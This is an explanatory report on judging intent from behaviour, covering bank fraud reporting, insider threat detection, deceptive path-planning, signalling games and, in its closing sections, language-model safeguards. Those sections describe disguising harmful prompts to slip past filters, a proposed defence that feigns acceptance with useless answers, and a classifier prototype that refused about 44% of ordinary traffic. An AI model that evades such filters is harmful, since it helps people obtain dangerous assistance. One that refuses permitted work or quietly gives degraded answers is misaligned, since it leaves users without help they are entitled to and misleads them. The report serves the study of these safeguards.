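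American banks must send suspicious activity reports on potentially illegal transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Nobody knows what share of these reports leads to an investigation or conviction. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful. Congress had told the Justice Department to supply arrest and conviction rates tied to the reports, but the department had not yet done so, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. In February 2024, GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) was still urging the department to develop a way to produce government-wide data on investigation outcomes.

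The partial evidence is hard to interpret. In an earlier review, GAO noted that one law enforcement agency publishes yearly totals of reports that led to investigations and indictments. Sources for an investigation by BuzzFeed News and its partners said that most reports are never read, but they were giving an impression rather than a count. That impression may also understate the reports' value, because investigators can search the database for a suspect's name long after a bank files a report.

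A bank that doesn't learn what came of its reports can train a model to predict which transfers its staff will report, but it can't find out whether the staff were right. Banks also have a reason to report when in doubt. Experts told BuzzFeed News that after flagging a suspicious transaction, a bank may still process it and profit from it, with almost no risk of prosecution. GAO reported that some banks question whether the system is worth what it costs them, given how little they hear about how the reports are used.

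### When an honest customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account. The customer uses the right password on their usual phone, so checks for impostors find nothing wrong. The payer's intent is innocent, but the requested payment would put money in a criminal's hands. The bank has to judge that effect, or the intent of a payee it may know little about.

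Context can help fraud detectors find bad intent. In April 2025, two customers came to a British bank branch after paying a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work. The roofers wanted another £15,000, and had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside. Staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van, UK Finance reports. The call was part of the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to spot possible victims. In 2025, the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented the theft of £58.8 million.

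British losses to authorised scams, in which victims make the payment themselves, rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. In some of these scams, a criminal redirects a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor. Losses to this kind fell. A service called Confirmation of Payee can catch them by checking the name the customer enters against the name on the receiving account. But in other scams the victim pays exactly the person they meant to pay, for instance for a fake investment, and losses to these rose 35%, to £437 million. Victims who trust the payee tend to ignore the bank's warnings. Many of these scams also start with small payments, which look ordinary and make later payments to the same person look familiar. Romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments.

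In October 2024 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. No other country has such a requirement, Seers reported for Reuters in 2026. The rule gave receiving banks a new reason to look for money mules (people or accounts that take in stolen money and pass it on). A victim's claim also identifies the account that received the money, which gives investigators a confirmed starting point that most laundering cases lack.

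Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that most banks responded by improving their monitoring of outgoing payments, and many added warnings about particular kinds of scam. In high-risk cases, specialist staff spoke to customers, which some called "breaking the spell". One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme began holding risky payments for review and monitoring incoming money more closely, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust* describes a change in the law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer.

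Frontier Economics found that scam losses over Britain's main instant payment system were about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The 19% rise was measured differently. Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid and, to compare periods fairly, counted only losses reported within six months. UK Finance dates scams by when the bank closed the claim, and includes international and business payments. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that dating by payment misses scams that victims take months or years to recognise. Frontier accepts that it can't yet assess those. Because some scams are identified so late, it is unclear whether investment scams in Britain are still growing, even though the country has some of the best scam data in the world.

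The fall is probably real for scams that victims report quickly, and the scheme probably helped. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from better controls. But the rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and some fraud may have moved elsewhere. International scam losses, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the scheme caused all of that rise, the net reduction would be about £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million that Frontier Economics estimates banks spend on extra prevention and administration. But Frontier also expects that fraud would have grown without the scheme, which would make its estimate of the benefit too low.

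Victims have clearly gained. Over the first 18 months, banks reimbursed £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to PSR (2026) data. Frontier puts the share at 65% when ineligible scams are included, up from 54% before the scheme. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which is some reassurance that the promise of refunds hasn't made customers careless. This evidence is indirect, because the rejection rate reflects how banks judge claims more than how carefully people pay. According to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the regulator planned to consult formally on the rules in December 2026.

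### Why fraud teams can learn from their mistakes

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank learns about a specific fraud it missed and can train its model on that case. A help desk may never find out which password reset led to a break-in, and someone who answers a stranger's question seldom hears what the stranger did with the answer. The bank also knows who its customers are, so it can link years of behaviour to one identified person, and a criminal can't easily start again with a clean record. This protection is incomplete, as UK Finance counted 21,141 cases in 2025 of criminals applying for a card account in somebody else's name.

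Card issuers can also undo most of their errors. If they wrongly block a card, a phone call usually fixes it, and if they miss a fraud, they almost always refund the customer. They can therefore act on alerts that are often wrong. Welfare and tax fraud systems have done the same and seriously harmed innocent people, who had no quick way to correct the mistake. Even banks find errors harder to undo once money leaves the account. Frontier Economics found that in authorised scams, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so the victim usually gets a refund while the criminal keeps the money. If the stranger asked for information instead, it can't be taken back once given, and there is no money to refund.

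## What have insider threat programmes learned about people who already have access?

An employer, like a bank, knows who most of its people are and has years of records about them. Insider threat programmes use those records to look for harm by people who already have access. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, by Shaw and Sellers, uses the US Defense Department's definition of an insider as a person who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This covers both an employee who sells secrets and one who falls for an outsider's trick and opens the wrong file, though only the first is hiding an intent.

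A malicious insider rarely needs a pretext. An engineer who plans to take the design of an unreleased phone to a competitor can open the file on an ordinary working day because the job requires it. A loyal engineer would do the same, so opening the file has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The two differ in what they do with the design afterwards, when it may be too late to prevent the theft.

### The US government's programme

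In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army private, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. In 2011 President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587*, which applies to every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks. Each agency head must appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on the agency's compliance. The order also created an Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop minimum standards for the executive branch. The White House issued the standards in November 2012, according to *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

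SecurityWeek reported at the time that the policy aims to prevent leaks, espionage and violence against the government. These acts may have little in common except that people with access commit them. Someone who leaks files out of conviction probably won't show the same warning signs as a spy with debts or an employee who brings a gun to work, but one programme has to watch for all of them.

### The critical path and how well it predicts

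Shaw and Sellers argue that insider cases share a pattern, which they call the critical path. It starts with personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or ties to an adversary. Stress at work, at home or over money follows, and the person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, such as arguing, missing work or breaking security rules. Finally, the organisation ignores the problem or handles it so harshly that the risk grows, though a good response can stop the person from going further.

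In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secret or controlled information to a foreign government. In cases involving computer systems, employers had already noticed concerning behaviour in 80% of offenders.

But these figures mean little without knowing how many ordinary employees show the same signs. If 80% of ordinary employees have also had a bad event at work, the 92% figure for offenders gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. Concerning behaviour is probably better evidence, but offenders are so rare that most employees who show it will be innocent.

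Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions they describe go on to do harm, and that very few employees show every factor. Looking for every factor should therefore produce fewer false positives, but it would miss offenders who show only some. They admit that the ability to predict who will act is "not well established".

Hindsight makes the path look more predictive than it is. Shaw and Sellers apply the path to Manning, to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780, and to Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. They find signs at every stage, but an equally thorough search of many blameless lives would also find family deaths, money trouble and angry letters. The final stage is especially hard to test because both inaction and harsh action count as a poor response, so almost anything an employer did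 before an attack can fit. The cases also come from offenders who were caught, so they reveal little about people who gave no sign.

Preparations for an attack are more specific evidence than stress or a difficult personality, because innocent employees have little reason to rehearse an attack or gather files they don't need. Shaw's later *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* includes "crime scripts", the sequences of steps that accompany insider acts. However, planning was noticeable in only 37% of the insider attacks in a study of financial firms that Shaw and Sellers cite.

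The path is more useful for assessing an employee who has already caused concern, which is the use Shaw and Sellers emphasise. Insider threats are more common among such employees than in the workforce as a whole, and an assessor can use the four stages to work out what to ask about and where help might be possible.

### How behaviour analytics works

User behaviour analytics looks for misuse in logs of what employees do on company systems. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018. The system covers access to documents, databases and internal websites.

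The software first learns a baseline of normal activity. Known cases of misuse are too few and too varied to learn from, so Facade trains on a year of past logs, on the assumption that nearly all of the activity in them was innocent. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) also describes a model that learns only from normal behaviour. For each access, Facade combines facts about the employee, such as job type and regular collaborators, with a list of who has opened the file before. It then pairs employees with files that someone else opened, and learns to tell these artificial pairs from the real ones.

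Next, the model scores how far each new access deviates from what it would expect. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, an ideal version would rank accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action | employee's context) / P(action)

The lower the lift, the more suspicious the access. If the phone design accounts for one in a million accesses across the company but one in a thousand by the hardware team, a hardware engineer who opens it has a lift of 1,000. If it accounts for only one in 100 million accesses by people in advertising sales, a salesperson who opens it has a lift of 0.01. Opening a file that few people open is therefore suspicious only if the employee wouldn't be expected to open it.

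Facade then discards alerts when several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time, because they probably share a business reason. For web requests and similar traffic, this filter cut the lowest false positive rates at which Facade could find attacks by a factor of more than 20. The filter is based on the assumption that compromising several employees is much harder for an attacker than compromising one.

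Finally, Facade groups each employee's unusual actions over a week, counts similar actions roughly once, and ranks employees for analysts to investigate. Google updates its personnel records on roles and teams every day, so that someone who changes jobs doesn't look like an intruder in the new department.

But personnel data can also distort the score. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied a model that reads a simulated employee's daily log and gives a higher score the worse it predicts the text. The score partly reflected the organisational and personality data in the log, not only the employee's behaviour. When the score counted only behaviour, the area under the ROC curve for telling an insider's incident days from the same person's normal days rose from 0.68 to 0.85.

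To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks seeking sensitive information outside their normal work, while more than 100,000 colleagues worked as usual. Analysts who checked the ten people Facade ranked as most suspicious each day would have found three or four of the fifteen. Roughly 40 checks for each attacker found is a manageable workload for a company of Google's size. Facade also detected real malicious activity within weeks of being introduced.

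However, the test suited the system because the volunteers had instructions to look outside their usual area. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee who, like the phone engineer, misuses files directly related to their own work. Google relies on other defences for those cases. Misuse that is common in the training data can also become part of the baseline. When the researchers added 256 copies of the simulated attacks to the training logs as normal activity, Facade did worse than random guessing at detecting the attacks.

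### Why results on the CERT dataset look too good

Employers rarely share their logs, so many researchers use Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset, which simulates activity at a company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one widely used version contains 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted for 70 employees. Malicious insiders therefore make up 7% of the simulated workforce, a far higher share than a normal employer would expect.

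*ADSAGE* (2020) reports that the best earlier detector on CERT data reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but that detector used only a small part of the data and relied on knowing whether an employee would later quit. Another detector caught 86% of threats but wrongly flagged 20% of innocent cases, or about 200,000 per million.

Even on this favourable data, most of a detector's alerts can be false. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used CERT, which it mistakenly describes as real company data, and 1.26% of the daily employee records were malicious. Only 22.5% of the alerts from the most precise version of its detector were correct, and that share would fall sharply at a real employer, where misuse is much rarer.

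Precision would probably be even lower with real employees. Kantchelian and colleagues note that CERT's innocent activity is randomly sampled, which makes it much more predictable than real work and leads to fewer false alarms. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) notes that some of the harmful acts, such as visiting a leak website, are also easy to spot. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the dataset contains no social engineering and no thefts where data is gathered in several phases. So although CERT is useful for comparing methods on the same cases, it can't show how many innocent people a real employer would investigate.

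### Workers who were never who they said they were

North Korea places thousands of remote IT workers in Western companies under false identities. Its government takes an estimated 85–90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The US Treasury estimates that the schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

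In November 2025 the Justice Department announced cases involving more than 136 American companies and $2.2 million in revenue, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes*. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, the seizure of about 187 devices and operations at more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. At these farms, helpers keep company laptops online so that workers abroad can control them. Prosecutors say two of the accused helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026, according to Greig's (2026) *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*. The revenue in these two sets of cases is less than 1% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone, so the workers investigators have exposed may not be typical.

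Some of these workers passed careful hiring checks. KnowBe4, a security training company, held four video interviews with one applicant, ran a background check and confirmed that the person matched the photo on the application. The applicant was using a stolen identity and an AI-altered photo. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that the company grew suspicious only after attempts from the new employee's laptop to transfer potentially harmful files and run unauthorised software.

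At Amazon, security software detected that someone was controlling an employee's laptop remotely. Analysts then compared the worker's CV with known North Korean patterns, and Amazon ended the worker's access within days. The company says it has blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get hired since April 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*.

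A baseline of the worker's own behaviour would be little help in such cases, because the logs contain only the impostor's activity. The critical path also fits poorly, because these workers hide their purpose before they apply and may show no decline that a manager could notice. It is more useful to compare the worker with other employees and with the claimed identity. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) lists signs such as a payment account in a different name and several accounts that use the same identity document. Finding the second sign requires linking the accounts, because each might look normal on its own.

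The FBI says no single indicator is reliable, because many also occur in legitimate remote work. It recommends combining weak signals from IT, personnel, security and managers, but warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives. Filtering out names linked to the schemes can also harm people whose identities the workers stole. North Korean teams have responded to better detection by paying more outsiders to take part in interviews and verify identities for them, which makes those checks less informative.

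### What monitoring may cost, and the case for support

Executive Order 13587 bars insider threat programmes from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Activity logs can't show which disclosures are protected, because an employee who gathers documents for an inspector general may leave the same trail as one who gathers them for a foreign government. Someone has to investigate to tell them apart, which may expose the whistleblower. The order itself gives employees no rights they can enforce against the government, so whistleblowers have to rely on other laws.

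Monitoring could also discourage colleagues from sharing what they know. In the study of financial firms, someone besides the insider had specific information about the plans in 31% of attacks. In 64% of those cases, or about one attack in five overall, a coworker had such information. But Shaw and Sellers write that employees often hesitate to report concerns because they fear ruining a career, suffering retaliation or accusing someone management favours. If employees expect every report to start a hostile investigation, they have more reason to stay silent.

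Google tries to limit the intrusion by excluding private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing from Facade's data. The company also explains the method to employees and checks that certain categories of staff aren't over-represented in the results. These are sensible precautions, but a detection test can't show whether they preserve trust.

There is some evidence that harsh treatment creates the threat it is meant to prevent. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who hacked his former employer several years after it dismissed him and said that humiliating treatment by security staff had motivated him. They also report that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage incidents in one study of critical infrastructure. Neither finding proves that gentler treatment would have prevented the harm, because offenders have a reason to blame others and employers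 are more likely to dismiss people who already cause trouble.

Still, support does less harm than surveillance when the prediction is wrong. According to a Small Wars Journal summary of a paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, people rarely turn malicious suddenly, which leaves time to help with debt, drinking or a grievance. Most innocent employees whose behaviour causes concern would lose little by being offered such help, but an investigation could damage their careers. That makes support a better first response to weak evidence of distress, even though case histories can't establish how much harm it prevents. Support wouldn't stop a North Korean worker or a contented spy.

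An employer can also reduce someone's access while offering help. After Manning had a violent episode and was demoted, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems. It could have suspended that access without predicting a leak.

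## What can be inferred from actions chosen to mislead?

Someone who knows that a bank or an employer is watching can choose actions partly for how they will look. Computer scientists and economists have studied this problem with simple models in which every action has a known cost. The models leave out much of real life, but researchers can use them to work out when a disguise destroys the evidence of intent and when some must remain.

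### Reasoning backwards from efficient actions

Goal recognition means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Most methods assume that people act fairly efficiently, so an action is evidence for goals it brings closer and against goals it sets back. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people reason this way in everyday life. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it efficiently. An observer works backwards, estimating how probable the actions would be under each possible goal and then applying Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal is. The model allows for some inefficiency, because people wander and make mistakes.

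To test the idea, the researchers showed 16 people animations of an "alien", drawn as a dot, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused along the way so viewers could rate how likely each goal was. While the path was the shortest route to both goals A and B, viewers rated the two about equally. In another version, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B, but the alien walked round the wall. Viewers then thought B less likely, although the alien had taken the same steps as in the first version.

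The best version of the model, which allowed for occasional changes of goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with the viewers' ratings. A crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, which makes the model's result less impressive. The model and the rule differed mainly when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not, and in those cases viewers did use the earlier path.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned the same idea into a formula that ordinary planning software can compute. For each possible goal, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't:

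cost difference = cheapest plan with the actions − cheapest plan without them

P(actions | goal) / P(not those actions | goal) = e^(−β × cost difference)

The constant β represents how strictly people stick to low-cost plans. A negative cost difference means the actions help reach the goal, so someone with that goal would probably take them.

Imagine an office building where the canteen and the server room are each seven steps from the front door. Both routes follow a hall for four steps, then split, with the canteen three steps to the left and the server room three steps to the right. Each room also has its own outside path, which takes nine steps from the front door. Let β be 1.

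A visitor walks down the hall. For either room, the trip costs 7 with the hall and 9 without it, so the cost difference is −2 and the probability of this behaviour is 88%. Four steps of careful observation have revealed nothing about which room the visitor wants. Then the visitor takes one step to the right. Someone who wanted the canteen would now have to turn back and walk nine steps in all instead of seven, so the probability of this behaviour under that goal falls to 12%. The likelihood ratio in this table compares the server room with the canteen:

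| Observed so far | Cost difference if the goal is the server room | Cost difference if the goal is the canteen | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| The hall and one step right | −2 | +2 | 7.4 |
| The hall and two steps right | −2 | +4 | 49 |

If one visitor in 50 goes to the server room, the probability that a particular visitor is going there is 2% in the hall, 13% after one step to the right and 50% after two.

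Goal recognition can predict the effect someone is working towards, but judging whether they mean harm takes other evidence. A technician with a repair to do would take the same route as a saboteur, and a loyal engineer opens the same file as one who plans to steal it.

One of Ramírez and Geffner's tests has the same limitation. They simulated a hacker attacking a set of servers, with an average of 15 possible goals. When the software saw a tenth of the hacker's actions, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first, and when it saw half, there were no ties. But every possible goal was an attack, so the software never had to tell a hacker from an administrator. The hacker also took the most efficient route and did nothing to mislead.

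### When the actor plans for an observer

If software can calculate how likely each goal looks from any point on a map, someone with a secret destination can use the same calculation to plan a misleading route. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) show how to do this and distinguish "hiding the real", which leaves the observer unsure, from "showing the false", which makes a decoy look more likely than the true destination.

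An intruder who wants the server room can hide that goal for free by walking down the hall like everyone else. To show a false goal, the intruder could visit the canteen first and then cross to the server room, which takes 13 steps instead of 7. Masters and Sardina derived a formula for how close to the real goal someone can get before deception becomes impossible, for an observer who initially considers both goals equally likely:

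distance = (cost from real goal to decoy + cost from start to real goal − cost from start to decoy) / 2

In the office building this is (6 + 7 − 7) / 2, or 3 steps. Deception therefore has to end at the junction, whichever route the intruder takes. The detour nearly doubles the walk, but the last three steps still reveal the intruder's destination.

Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems set on video-game maps. The shortest fully deceptive route, on which the real goal never looked the most likely until deception had to end, was 15% longer than the shortest route overall. A route that visited a decoy first was 74% longer. But even the shortest route, which involves no intent to deceive, still concealed its destination in 40% of cases halfway to the point where deception had to end. An observer therefore can't treat ambiguity as a sign of bad intent.

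The model favours the deceiver because its observer doesn't expect deception and in effect judges only by the person's current location. As Masters and Sardina acknowledge, a human who saw someone reach the canteen and keep walking would immediately rule it out as the destination. An observer who met the same trick repeatedly could also learn from it, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses that situation. In the hall, though, an observer could learn only that the steps are uninformative, because honest visitors and intruders take identical ones.

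Intruders in a computer network may be able to hide some of their actions altogether. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) designed software that fills in the missing steps from a library of attack plans. It can infer a hidden action from a later one that depends on it. For example, an intruder who controls a machine must first have gained access to it. The software can also infer an action from its effects. An intruder may delete the event logs unseen, but the system's owner can see that they are gone. Geib and Goldman compare this to a country that might build nuclear weapons in secret but would struggle to hide a test.

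In one example, the software is given only the facts that someone broke in and that the logs are missing, and it allows for at most three hidden actions. It finds nine sequences that fit, all of which include an earlier scan of the system and the deletion of the logs. But theft and vandalism remain equally likely goals, because both plans use those steps.

It also assumes every report is true, so an intruder could mislead it by planting a false one. Geib and Goldman accept that an observer facing hostile people has to question this assumption. Their example library contains only attacks, so it doesn't include harmless activity such as an administrator clearing out old logs. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* describes a more realistic problem, in which a few hostile agents operate covertly in a large and mostly harmless population. It notes that most research on plan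 recognition has studied people who act openly.

### Changing the environment so that goals show sooner

An organisation that controls the building or the procedure can arrange it so that people reveal their goals earlier. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps anyone can take along an efficient route before their goal becomes clear. In the office building it is 4 steps, the length of the shared hall.

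Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport where passengers walk from one entrance to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger can take four steps before having to turn toward one or the other. One well-placed barrier reduces that number to zero without changing the length of the shortest route to either set of gates. They insist on keeping these routes the same length for the sake of the people who use the building.

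The condition is harder to meet in the office building. If its owners closed the hall, everyone would have to use the outside paths, and each visitor's first step would reveal their destination. But everyone, including the great majority who only want lunch, would walk nine steps instead of seven. Whether closing the hall is worthwhile depends on how much harm an intruder could do and how many people would take the longer route.

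A help desk could use the same idea by handling password resets and phone number changes through separate procedures. A thief who wanted to change the phone number would then have to ask for that at the start, rather than lead up to it with an ordinary password reset the way the callers in the Clorox complaint allegedly did.

The original method assumes that people always take an optimal route and that the observer sees every step. Later work relaxes both assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) covers people who act less efficiently, and *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* handles unseen steps by choosing where to put sensors. Masters and Sardina point out a side effect that neither change removes. An environment that reveals goals sooner also lets a deceiver point convincingly to a decoy sooner. Redesign is therefore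 safest when the decoy takes a lot of effort to approach, or when the harmful goal will still become visible in time for someone to act.

### Signals that an impostor can't afford

Honest people usually want the observer to recognise that they are honest, and may be willing to go to some trouble for it. Economists study this situation with signalling games. The sender knows a private fact, such as whether they are honest, and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the fact, and decides how to respond.

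Suppose that a gatekeeper accepts only people who hold a certain credential. Acceptance is worth 10 to an impostor and 10 to an honest user, and the credential costs an honest user 2. The result depends on what it costs the impostor:

| Cost to an impostor | Impostor's net gain | Honest user's net gain | Who gets the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 8 | Honest users only |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | Everyone |

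If the credential costs an impostor 12, the impostor would lose by getting it. In this separating outcome, honest and dishonest people choose different signals, so the gatekeeper can tell them apart. If it costs an impostor 6, both groups get the credential. In this pooling outcome, everyone sends the same signal, and the gatekeeper knows only the base rate. Honest users still incur a cost of 2 each, although the credential no longer distinguishes them from impostors.

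A credential deters impostors only if it costs them more than acceptance is worth. One that costs them 6 fails, even though that is three times what it costs honest people, because acceptance is worth more than 6. One that costs them 12 stops working if acceptance becomes worth 20, or if they can use it for two requests worth 10 each. Likewise, an identity check that protects a small account may be too weak for a large one.

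An imperfect detector can make up for a weak credential. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to an impostor and the credential costs 6. If the gatekeeper catches more than 40% of the impostors who hold the credential, their expected gain from acceptance falls below 6 and the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

A pretext, by contrast, takes almost no effort or sacrifice to offer, which makes it what game theorists call cheap talk. Cheap talk can be informative when the sender and receiver want similar things, but an impostor and a gatekeeper don't. "I've just come back from holiday" is useful to a help desk only if the agent can check it, or if the caller would lose something by getting it wrong.

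Technology can also make a signal less informative by reducing the effort needed to produce it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the online labour market Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. A letter tailored to the job had suggested an able applicant, partly because it took effort to write. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, which a writing tool can't produce. The study concerns ability rather than malice, and it measures how employers responded, not how well applicants worked. But a gatekeeper who relies on a well-written explanation to judge intent has the same problem.

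### Rules that people adapt to

A gatekeeper who uses software to sort many people has to choose a rule, knowing that people may change their behaviour to satisfy it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled this in *Strategic Classification* as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule. The Contestant sees it and may spend money or effort to change his or her features before the Jury applies it. The Jury aims to classify people correctly according to their original features.

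Their example is a school that knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If it selects pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. If the school wants families who originally owned at least 50 books, and any family would buy up to 30 more to get a place, a threshold of 50 admits every family that started with 20 or more. A threshold of 80 admits exactly the families the school wanted, because a family must start with at least 50 books to reach it.

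This solution works when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable, meaning that the cost of changing from x to y has the form

cost(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

where c₁ and c₂ each assign a number to a position. For books, both are simply the price of the collection. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), the best rule under such costs is always a threshold. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

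Under the higher threshold, an honest family with 60 books must buy 20 more that it doesn't want, and one that can't afford them, or hasn't heard of the rule, loses its place. A gatekeeper who tightens a check because they expect everyone to game it will wrongly reject honest people who don't. Keeping the rule secret isn't a reliable solution because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

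They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, setting the cost of changing each feature to roughly reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a link to malicious software, for instance, is expensive because the message then no longer serves its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and spammers gamed the system only slightly. This is encouraging because gatekeepers can usually only guess what a disguise costs.

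### A model of disguised prompts

In *Concealment of Intent*, Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025) applied game theory to people who hide a harmful purpose in a request to a language model. In their model, an attacker has a purpose and can present the request in many ways. The defender's filter checks both the request and the answer, and its accuracy can vary with the combination of purpose and presentation. The main assumption is that these accuracies add up to a fixed total, the filter's capacity. The defender can therefore get better at catching one combination only by getting worse at another.

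Attackers look for the filter's weak points, so the defender has to avoid leaving any presentation less well covered than the others. If all purposes are equally common, the attacker's success rate settles at

success rate = 1 − capacity / (number of purposes × number of presentations)

With 10 purposes, 100 presentations and a capacity of 500, the filter stops half of the harmful requests. If attackers can choose from 1,000 presentations and the capacity stays the same, the filter stops only 5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attacker has a structural advantage.

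This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the filter's capacity is fixed. A filter that learned to recognise a purpose however someone expressed it would improve on many combinations at once, and new presentations would help the attacker much less. Experiments with real language models showed that hiding the purpose can get harmful requests past filters, but they didn't establish that capacity is fixed.

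The model also contains no honest users. The payoff includes no penalty for refusing an innocent request, so only the capacity limit prevents the defender from refusing every request. Wu and colleagues propose a defence in which the system sometimes seems to accept a harmful request but returns a harmless, uninformative answer, to mislead attackers about its weak points. An innocent person whom the system wrongly suspected would get the same useless answer, perhaps without realising it, and the payoff includes no penalty for this either.

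Finally, the simplified payoff gives the attacker full value for any answer that gets through, however much the disguise has changed the question. In the spam models, disguise lowers the attacker's payoff. A heavily disguised question may likewise get an answer that is less useful for the hidden purpose.

If disguise were free and complete, observers could infer nothing about intent from what people do. Inference therefore needs either an act that malicious people must perform and innocent people rarely do, or a signal that is too costly to fake. Seeing such an act can still leave a lot of doubt when malicious requests are rare. A costly signal can avoid this problem, because impostors who would lose money by faking it have no reason to apply.

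## How well do language models judge intent within one conversation?

A language model that gets a request from a stranger usually has only the conversation to go on. It can't check who the person is by calling back on a number from company records, and anyone can claim to be a nurse. It has to judge intent from the wording of the request, the earlier messages and the effect an answer would have.

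Developers can have intent judged at several points. They can train the model itself to refuse some requests. They can also use separate classifiers, often smaller models, to check what the user sends and what the model writes back. A monitor is a second system that reads an AI system's conversations or actions, flags suspected harm, and can judge the conversation as a whole.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

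*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what isn't, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each rule, and the classifiers learn from these. One classifier checks the user's input. As the model writes its answer, the other keeps estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold.

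The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. These matter most because someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to make a weapon. About 183 active participants tried to jailbreak a prototype for payments of up to $15,000. None of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. On a sample of their prompts, safety training alone cut the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

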